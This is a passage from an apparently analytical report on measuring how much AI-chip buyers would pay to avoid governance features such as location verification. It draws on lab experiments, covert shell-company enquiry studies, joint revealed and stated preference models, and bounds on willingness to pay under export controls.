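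If chip buyers were similar, many would accept the private version in the menu, or even the standard one, for a modest discount. But Elsinger and colleagues' results don't show why the others wanted anonymity. Someone who wanted to hide income from the tax office and someone who wanted to hide a medical bill from the bank would both prefer the anonymous version.

Laboratory experiments can remove unlawful reasons for wanting anonymity. *Central bank digital currencies, crypto currencies and anonymity* describes using such experiments to test whether privacy affects the demand for money. If two means of payment differ only in anonymity, the extra amount participants would pay for the anonymous one is close to the definition of *w*, although a company buying chips has more to lose than a laboratory participant.

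Magin, Neyer and Stevens (2026), in *Central Bank Digital Currency as a New Means of Payment*, studied the same question in a small experimental market. In each of 10 rounds, participants divided 10 units of experimental money among three means of payment, which stood for cash, bank deposits and a digital currency. The researchers called them only "means of payment" 1, 2 and 3 so that participants wouldn't bring in their opinions about real money. Participants then bought goods from computerised sellers and kept what they earned from each purchase after costs, so they had no tax to avoid.

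Cash was anonymous and always accepted, but each cash purchase cost 0.60 units. A deposit purchase cost 0.38 units, but other participants could see what the user had earned, and sellers accepted deposits 81% of the time. A unit of cash was therefore worth 0.40, and a unit of deposits 0.81 × 0.62 = 0.50 on average. Someone who put all 10 units into cash gave up about 1 unit per round, but may have done so for anonymity or to be sure the seller would accept the payment.

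The digital currency allowed a cleaner comparison because Magin and colleagues tested anonymous and non-anonymous versions with otherwise identical terms. Whether participants adopted the currency depended strongly on its one-time fee. They used deposits less when the currency was anonymous. Tax evasion can't explain this effect because nobody could evade tax. But "anonymous" here meant that other participants couldn't see a person's earnings, which is very different from hiding chips from a government.

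Researchers could do something similar with chips by asking about the same location check on two products, one under export controls and one that anyone may buy and resell. A reseller has no reason to pay to avoid the check on the unrestricted chip. If *w* averages 2% of the price for the unrestricted chip and 5% for the controlled one, the controls may account for the extra 3 percentage points. That difference would reflect smuggling, but also lawful buyers' fear of investigations and dislike of American rules.

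The two chips would have to be as similar as possible. Companies are likely to use their most powerful chips for their most secret work, so they might have a larger *w* for the controlled chip even if they never planned to break any rules. One solution is to describe the same chip to all respondents and tell a random half of them that the US government has just lifted all controls on it. The survey would then measure how buyers react to the controls themselves, though some respondents might not believe the change would last.

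### Posing as a customer

Researchers can also contact companies without telling them about the study. Findley, Nielson and Sharman did this in *Global Shell Games* with firms that set up shell companies, which exist on paper but have no real business. Shell companies are usually legal, but criminals use untraceable ones to hide money. International rules require that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company, so firms that sell shell companies should check their customers' identities.

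The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Every consultant wanted to limit legal liability, pay less tax and keep the arrangement confidential, but the researchers randomly varied other details. In the standard version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or Australia. In other versions, the consultant worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, or for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia, a detail meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. In another, the consultant offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

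These are the results from the international part of the study:

| Enquiry | Number sent | Required no identification | Required some identification | Required certified identification | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard customer | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Offer to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
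| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Firms were about as willing to sell an untraceable company to the customer who posed a corruption risk as to the standard customer. They were less willing when the enquiry suggested terrorism, but about one in 18 still asked for no identification.

Findley and colleagues conclude that extra money persuaded a significant share of firms to break the rules, but their evidence is mixed. Offering extra money lowered the share of firms that required certified identification from 18.9% to 14.2%, but the share that required no identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%. Chance could explain the second drop. More firms also failed to reply, so the offer may have scared some careful firms away. An offer to pay more for an ungoverned chip could have the same effect, because the seller can infer something about the buyer from it.

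#### Why posed enquiries can be worth the trouble

Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017), in *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, followed the covert enquiries with an open survey of the same firms, using similar customers but asking for the firms' consent. The response rates and results differed from those of the covert enquiries. The researchers point to two causes: firms that agree to take part aren't typical, and they try to look good. Both would also affect a survey of chip buyers.

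Enquiries from researchers posing as customers can also test whether a firm's stated reasons are sincere. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) could not tell directly whether firms gave their real reasons for refusing a customer. But refusal rates hardly differed between high-risk and low-risk customers, so few firms can have been refusing because of the risk. Similarly, a neocloud that says it avoids Fleet Intelligence to protect its customers' secrets should, if sincere, object less when the customer's work is public.

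Silence is harder to interpret. When Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent a harmless follow-up message to international firms that had never replied, 91% ignored it too. Most were simply not answering emails, so an analyst who counted silence as refusal would have greatly overestimated how careful the firms were.

#### Adapting the method to chips

The easiest version for chips would test sellers, as the shell-company study did. A researcher could pose as a customer offering 5% extra to rent machines that aren't enrolled in Fleet Intelligence. Some enquiries would mention trade secrets, others a data-protection law in the customer's home country, and others a parent company in Shenzhen. The replies would show which customers a neocloud will help to avoid monitoring, and at what price, but not what the neocloud would pay to avoid being monitored itself.

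To learn about buyers, the researcher would have to pose as a seller of ungoverned chips. Half the offers could stress that the chip reveals nothing about its workload, and the other half that nobody can check its location. If a company replies only to the location offer, that would hint that it has something to hide about where the chips are going, though it might just want to keep a site secret.

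Such an experiment would need about 200 companies for each version of the offer to reliably distinguish a reply rate of 10% from one of 20%. That is roughly twice as many as Liquid Compute tracks. The shell-company researchers waited at least three months before approaching a firm again, to avoid suspicion. There are far fewer chip buyers, and they would probably soon start telling each other about an unfamiliar seller.

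Making fake offers of scarce chips also raises greater ethical problems than the study by Findley and colleagues did. They estimated that each reply took a firm three to five minutes. They never bought a company, signed nothing under a false name, destroyed the information that identified firms, and had approval from an ethics board. A fake chip offer could take a buyer days of work and lead it to turn down a real seller. If the offer seemed to involve smuggled chips, the researchers could also be encouraging a crime. Posing as a customer who asks for a price is much easier to justify.

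### Lawful buyers mistaken for smugglers

Even an accurate test for smuggling will flag more lawful companies than smugglers if smugglers are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 buyers are smugglers and that a menu test flags 80% of the smugglers and 10% of the lawful buyers. It flags 8 smugglers and 19 lawful companies, so about 70% of the companies it flags are lawful.

A second test with the same accuracy could help. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about six smugglers and two lawful companies would fail both. But the errors are probably related, since a bank that refuses all outside connections would likely fail both a menu test and a survey about sending reports to a neutral body.

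These mistakes also make the estimated cost of a mandate too low. Suppose each company buys the same number of chips, the 19 lawful companies that fail the test would pay $1,000 per chip to avoid the feature, and the other 171 lawful companies would pay $200. An analyst who treats every company that fails as a smuggler and ignores its losses would leave out 36% of the burden on lawful buyers.

Suspicion alone can harm a company. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, has been under investigation in the United States and Singapore for more than a year over suspected chip diversion, and it denies any wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware, the owner of its data centre in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract in April and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. A company whose survey answer raised suspicion could face similar trouble if its chip supplier or landlord found out.

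Guessing a company's motive from its country could make the errors worse. In the shell-company study, a customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to be offered an untraceable company, but only about eight in rich countries. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) also found that firms in rich countries followed the rules less than those in tax havens or developing countries. An analyst relying on reputation would have suspected the wrong firms. Malaysia's role in chip smuggling is likewise a poor reason to assume that a particular Malaysian hospital wants to hide something.

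If buyers learn that refusing a privacy-preserving version of a governance feature makes them suspects, both lawful companies and smugglers will say in surveys that they accept it, whatever they think of it. Researchers should therefore report only the estimated share of buyers with each motive, along with the error rates, and keep individual answers away from chipmakers and export officials. Inspectors who need to know whether a particular company is smuggling chips should try to locate the chips instead of relying on survey answers.

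## Combining the methods and predicting how many buyers would switch

Surveys can cover chips that nobody sells yet, but buyers may exaggerate in their answers. Purchase records show what buyers paid, but apparently none cover two AI chips that differ only in a governance feature. Transport economists have long faced the same problem with new trains and cars, and one of their solutions is to fit a single model to both kinds of data.

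### Joint estimation

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed this method in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied it to a Japanese rail route in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. The route's operator wanted to know how many travellers would switch from buses and cars to rail if it ran more high-grade trains. Economists still use the method, for example in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), which applies it to e-scooters and shared electric bikes that appeared only in some of the survey's scenarios.

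For chips, the model would have two equations:

Purchases: *V* = *βx* + *αq*

Survey: *V* = *μ*(*βx* + *γz*)

*V* is a chip's utility, excluding a random term. *x* is the attributes that appear in both the purchase data and the survey, such as price, speed and delivery time. *q* is the factors that matter only in real purchases, such as an existing contract with a supplier, and *z* is those that appear only in the survey, including the governance feature. The scale parameter *μ* allows for different amounts of noise in the two sources, and is below 1 if buyers choose less consistently in the survey than in real purchases.

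Software estimates all the coefficients together, using the same logit method as a choice experiment. To make a forecast, the analyst adds the survey's coefficient for the governance feature to the purchase equation.

In the invented choice experiment, the coefficients were −0.08 for each 1% added to the price, −0.10 for each month of waiting, −0.05 for each 1% loss of speed and −0.40 for location verification. Suppose purchase records, which don't cover location verification, give −0.16 for price, −0.20 for waiting and −0.10 for speed. These are all double the survey's figures, so *μ* is 0.5 and the location coefficient becomes −0.80. Willingness to pay to avoid the check, *w*, is still 5% of the price, because 0.80 ÷ 0.16 equals 0.40 ÷ 0.08.

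The forecast changes even though *w* doesn't. If the ungoverned chip costs 10% more, the survey alone predicts that 40% of buyers will choose it. The prediction falls to 31% with the purchase coefficients, because buyers who choose more consistently are less likely to pay more than the feature's absence is worth to them.

Now suppose the price coefficient in the purchase records is −0.24, while the other two coefficients are still double the survey's. Buyers evidently care more about price when they are spending money. Using the purchase coefficient for price gives a *w* of 0.80 ÷ 0.24 = 3.3%, or $1,000 on a $30,000 chip instead of $1,500.

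Purchase records can correct the estimated price response in this way, but not the estimated dislike of the feature. Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey-only terms can combine the effect of a new service with survey biases. If neoclouds exaggerate their dislike of location checks to defeat a mandate, *γ* will be too large, and purchase records for existing chips won't reveal the error.

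Without a survey, it is hard to separate the effects of speed and price in purchase records, because the newest chips tend to be both the fastest and the most expensive. It is also often unclear what else a buyer could have bought, so researchers should ask buyers which offers they turned down.

### Testing whether the sources agree

The joint model assumes that buyers make the same trade-offs between price, speed and delivery in purchases and in surveys. Analysts can test this by estimating a separate model for each and checking how much worse the joint model fits.

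Morikawa and colleagues published the figures needed for such a test. Their separate models had log-likelihoods, a measure of fit, of −149.25 and −271.18, which add up to −420.43. The joint model's was −427.59, and twice the difference is 14.3. Because the joint model has three fewer free parameters, a value above 7.8 is evidence against shared trade-offs at the usual 5% level. The rail data therefore fail the test, although the threshold is only approximate because the same people answered more than once.

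The estimated value of an hour saved on a business trip was about 1,500 yen from actual trips, 400 yen from the survey and 560 yen from the joint model. None of these estimates is precise, but the joint one is much closer to the estimate from the survey, which supplied 434 of the 689 observations. A large chip survey could likewise outweigh a small set of purchase records, and the estimated price response would then come mostly from what buyers said.

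The survey company SurveyEngine's manual, *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, treats a failed test as a sign that the two datasets can't be combined. That seems too strict, since the analyst can estimate separate coefficients for the attributes on which the datasets disagree. But the datasets must share at least one coefficient for the analyst to estimate *μ*.

*Predicting versus testing* (Volinskiy, Adamowicz and Veeman, 2011) proposes another test, which uses the survey estimates to predict real choices and the estimates from real choices to predict survey answers. A chip researcher could check whether the survey estimates predict which chips the same firms bought last year. Accurate predictions would support the survey's estimates for price and speed, but not for governance features.

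*Combining RP and SP data* points out that a popular shortcut for joint estimation treats all observations as independent, which isn't true when one person answers a dozen survey questions. The survey and market samples may also contain different kinds of buyer. Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg dealt with this in *Reality Check* by linking preferences to buyers' characteristics, even when the two datasets recorded different characteristics. Their joint model predicted held-out minivan purchases better than a model based on the survey alone. For chips, the relevant characteristics might be a firm's size, its country and whether it serves government customers.

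### A car forecast compared with sales

*A Dynamic Household Alternative-fuel Vehicle Demand Model* (Sheng, 1999) combined Californian households' car purchases with their answers about hypothetical electric, natural-gas and methanol vehicles. The households' choices were noisier in the survey than in the market, with a *μ* of 0.70. Sheng then forecast which new vehicles 2,226 households would buy in 1998 and compared the forecast shares of each body type with 1997 sales statistics.

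| Body type | Survey alone | Joint model | Actual sales, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cars | 20.8% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Midsize and large cars | 18.3% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Sports cars | 16.0% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Trucks | 6.7% | 13.3% | 17.4% |
| Vans | 6.2% | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Sport utility vehicles | 32.0% | 13.6% | 15.9% |

The joint model was wrong by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the survey alone, though it did worse on vans. The sales figures were already public when Sheng finished the work, so this wasn't a blind test. The sample was also unweighted and may not have represented the car market.

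More importantly for chips, body types were already on the market, and Sheng's joint forecast took their coefficients from actual purchases. The new fuels are a closer match to a governance feature because only the survey covered them. The survey data alone predicted that 20% of new vehicles would run on something other than petrol. The joint model predicted 5%, which Sheng still considered unlikely. Adding used cars to the choices reduced the forecast to about 2%.

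Whitehead, Noonan and Marquardt (2014), in *Criterion and predictive validity of revealed and stated preference data*, tested a correction for exaggeration more directly. During a concert season in North Carolina, they asked concertgoers how many more concerts they planned to attend, and after the season they asked how many they had attended. The 38 people with usable answers had overstated their future attendance by an average of 2.26 concerts. Using only the earlier answers, the researchers estimated the overstatement with a joint model at 1.70 concerts, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 2.67.

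The interval includes the true figure, but it is wide for people who attended fewer than four concerts on average. Researchers could estimate a similar correction for the number of chips that firms plan to order, but it would not correct an exaggerated dislike of monitoring.

Adding stated preferences from a survey to purchase data doesn't always improve forecasts. *Combining Revealed and Stated Preferences to Forecast Customer Behaviour* (2003) reports three company case studies in which it did not. The companies already had records of the behaviour they wanted to predict. A chip survey is worth its cost mainly for features and choices that purchase records don't yet cover.

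### Bounds when no source is clean

Where the assumptions of joint estimation are too doubtful, a researcher can calculate a range for *w* instead of a single figure. A buyer who pays $600 more for an otherwise identical ungoverned chip has a *w* of at least $600. One who could have bought that chip but took the governed one has a *w* of at most $600. Other observations also give limits, but often only for certain buyers:

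| Observation | Limit on *w* | Buyers it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| An operator enrols in Fleet Intelligence while it is free and optional | At most zero | Operators that enrolled before they knew about audits |
| An authority cancels a tender rather than pay €300,000 more for unmonitored chips | At most €300,000 for the order | That authority, with its current budget |
| A smuggled chip sells for more in China than locally | At most the price difference, minus smuggling costs | Resellers who ship to China |
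| Someone sells a reliable way to defeat the feature | At most the cost of using it | Buyers willing to break the rules |
| A buyer takes a slower ungoverned chip at the same price | At least the value of the lost speed | That buyer, if it had no other reason |

Refusals are often more informative than purchases. An authority that pays 15% more for a sovereign cloud may be paying for local support, so its *w* for avoiding foreign monitoring alone could be zero. If an authority refuses the same package at that price, its *w* is at most 15% plus the value it places on any functions the package lacks.

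Suppose 40 of 100 operators would pay $300 more for an ungoverned chip, and 10 of those would pay $1,500 more. If nobody would pay to have the feature, the average *w* is at least (10 × $1,500 + 30 × $300) ÷ 100 = $240. The average has no upper limit until we know the most the top 10 would pay. If they could defeat the feature for $5,000 and were willing to do so, the average would be at most $1,130. The number of buyers who would switch is easier to estimate. At a premium of $600, it is between 10 and 40.

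Stated intentions give much wider bounds. In 1990, Charles Manski worked out what such answers imply in the best case, when people predict their own behaviour as well as anyone could. Suppose buyers say they will switch whenever they think it more likely than not, and their expectations are right on average. Then at least half of those who say yes will switch, and at most half of those who say no will. If 30% say yes, between 15% and 65% of all buyers will switch.

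*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) develops bounds for cases where the survey and the purchase data cover different people. For example, if 30% of buyers choose ungoverned chips and 80% of a separate sample object to foreign control, then between 10% and 30% of all buyers do both, provided that the two samples represent the same population. More data won't narrow that range unless it links buyers' survey answers to their purchases.

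When the same people appear in both the survey and the data on actual choices, Méango and colleagues use the survey answers to sort them into types, then estimate the effect from what each type actually did. In their retirement example, stated plans implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices implied a smaller effect, and combining the two sources gave a result close to that smaller estimate. The method would need data on real choices between governed and ungoverned chips, so it could become useful once some buyers have both options.

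### Why the average misleads

In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) found that a model combining stated and revealed preferences fitted Californian car choices much better when it let tastes differ between households. Among chip buyers, such differences could matter more than the average taste.

Take 1,000 invented buyers who each need one chip. Twenty are evaders who would pay 100% more for an ungoverned chip, 280 are worried about sovereignty and would pay 12% more, and 700 would pay 1% more. The mean *w* is

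(0.02 × 100%) + (0.28 × 12%) + (0.70 × 1%) = 6.06%.

The mean *w* is 6%, but no buyer's *w* is close to that, and the evaders account for a third of the mean. At a premium of either 5% or 10%, 300 of the 1,000 buyers would switch to ungoverned chips, including the 20 evaders. At 20%, only the evaders would switch. An analyst who assumed that every buyer had the mean *w* would predict that all 1,000 would switch at 5% and none at 10%.

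Of the 300 buyers who switch at 10%, 93% are not evading anything, so a policymaker could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the total. At 20%, every buyer who switches is an evader, but only because this example has no lawful buyers with a very large *w*.

The next table shows what happens if the analyst has misjudged the buyers.

| What is actually true | Mean *w* | Switch at 10% more | Switch at 20% more |
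|---|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions are right | 6.1% | 300, including 20 evaders | 20, all evaders |
| Half of the "sovereignty" buyers are evaders who would pay 100% more | 18.4% | 300, including 160 evaders | 160, all evaders |
| The 20 "evaders" are lawful firms with secret sites | 6.1% | 300, no evaders | 20, no evaders |
| Only 180 buyers care about sovereignty, and 800 would pay 1% | 5.0% | 200, including 20 evaders | 20, all evaders |
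| Sovereignty buyers would pay 9%, not 12% | 5.2% | 20, all evaders | 20, all evaders |

If half of the sovereignty buyers are actually evaders, the forecast at a 10% premium is still 300 buyers switching, so sales that matched it wouldn't reveal the mistake. The analyst would discover it only at a higher price, when 160 buyers switched instead of the predicted 20. If the 20 supposed evaders are actually lawful, the forecast is right at every price, and only the motive tests could reveal the error.

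Lowering the sovereignty buyers' *w* by 3 percentage points reduces the mean by less than 1 point but cuts the number of buyers who switch at a 10% premium from 300 to 20. Real buyers wouldn't all have the same *w*, so the number switching would change more gradually. If the 280 sovereignty buyers' *w* values were spread evenly between 6% and 18%, about 207 buyers would switch at a 10% premium and 90 at 15%. Researchers should therefore estimate *w* most carefully near the premium that buyers are likely to face.

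These figures are for buyers, not chips. At a 10% premium, evaders are only 7% of the buyers who switch, but they buy 42% of the ungoverned chips if each evader orders 500 chips and each sovereignty buyer orders 50.

### Adding the cost of a worse chip

Under a mandate, few lawful buyers will find an ungoverned chip that is otherwise identical. Their alternatives will mostly be older chips or chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei. A buyer will switch only if *w* is larger than the sum of the price difference, the value of the lost performance, and the cost of switching.

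Suppose the governed chip costs $30,000, and its power, space and networking cost another $10,000 over its life. An older ungoverned chip is 40% slower, costs $20,000 and has the same running costs. A buyer needs 1.67 older chips to do the work of one governed chip.

On chip prices alone, the older option costs $33,300, or 11% more than the governed chip, so the 20 evaders and 280 sovereignty buyers would switch. With running costs included, the older option costs $50,000, compared with $40,000 for the governed chip. The extra $10,000 is 33% of the governed chip's price, so only the 20 evaders might switch. The older chip would have to cost less than about $16,200 to attract the sovereignty buyers.

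Even buyers who want to evade governance might not want an older ungoverned chip. A reseller who would pay double for an ungoverned version of the newest chip cares about what customers in China will pay, and those customers may pay far less for an older one. How much the lost speed matters also depends on the workload, as it did with the H20.

A domestic chip may also require a company to rewrite its software. If the rewrite costs $2 million, a company buying 5,000 chips spends $400 per chip on it, or about 1.3% of the $30,000 price, while a company buying 100 chips spends $20,000 per chip, or 67%. Large buyers could therefore switch at a premium that would keep small buyers with Nvidia, even if both disliked the governance feature equally.

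Buyers can also keep the machines they have. In Sheng's data, 1,561 of the 2,226 households made no change to their vehicles during the period. A forecast in which every firm must choose a new chip will exaggerate how quickly buyers switch and miss those who avoid the feature by delaying an upgrade.

### What to collect first

A researcher with a modest budget should start with the data that will soon be impossible to get. Nvidia has not yet said when its Fleet Intelligence requirement takes effect, so there is still time to record prices and rental rates for an event study. Saving tender notices before buyers delete them also costs little.

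The next step is to interview about a dozen of the largest buyers, including their security and legal staff. They can say which features they would refuse at any price, which offers they have turned down, and what they would buy instead. The interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they can prevent expensive mistakes in a later survey, such as testing surcharges that are too low.

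The researcher can then calculate bounds from the prices, tenders and interviews. If ungoverned alternatives would cost at least 30% more in total, and no lawful buyer's *w* appears to exceed 15%, a larger survey is unlikely to change the forecast. If *w* seems close to the likely cost of switching for many buyers, a choice experiment is worth paying for.

That experiment should concentrate its prices around the likely cost of switching and include slower chips as well as ungoverned ones. It should also vary what the feature reports and who receives the reports, to help separate buyers' motives. Each firm should describe its last real order and the offers it rejected. Having survey answers and purchases from the same buyers makes joint estimation easier and costs little extra.

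If money remains, researchers could ask a cloud company to offer some customers a real rebate for using monitored machines. This test comes late because it needs a willing partner and the survey results can help decide which rebates to test. Indirect questions about smuggling should wait, since there are probably too few firms to get a precise answer.

The researcher should set aside money to contact the same firms a year later and compare their orders with the forecast. Whitehead and colleagues sent a follow-up survey to about 120 people and got only 38 usable responses, so the researcher should ask firms during the first interview to commit to a second.
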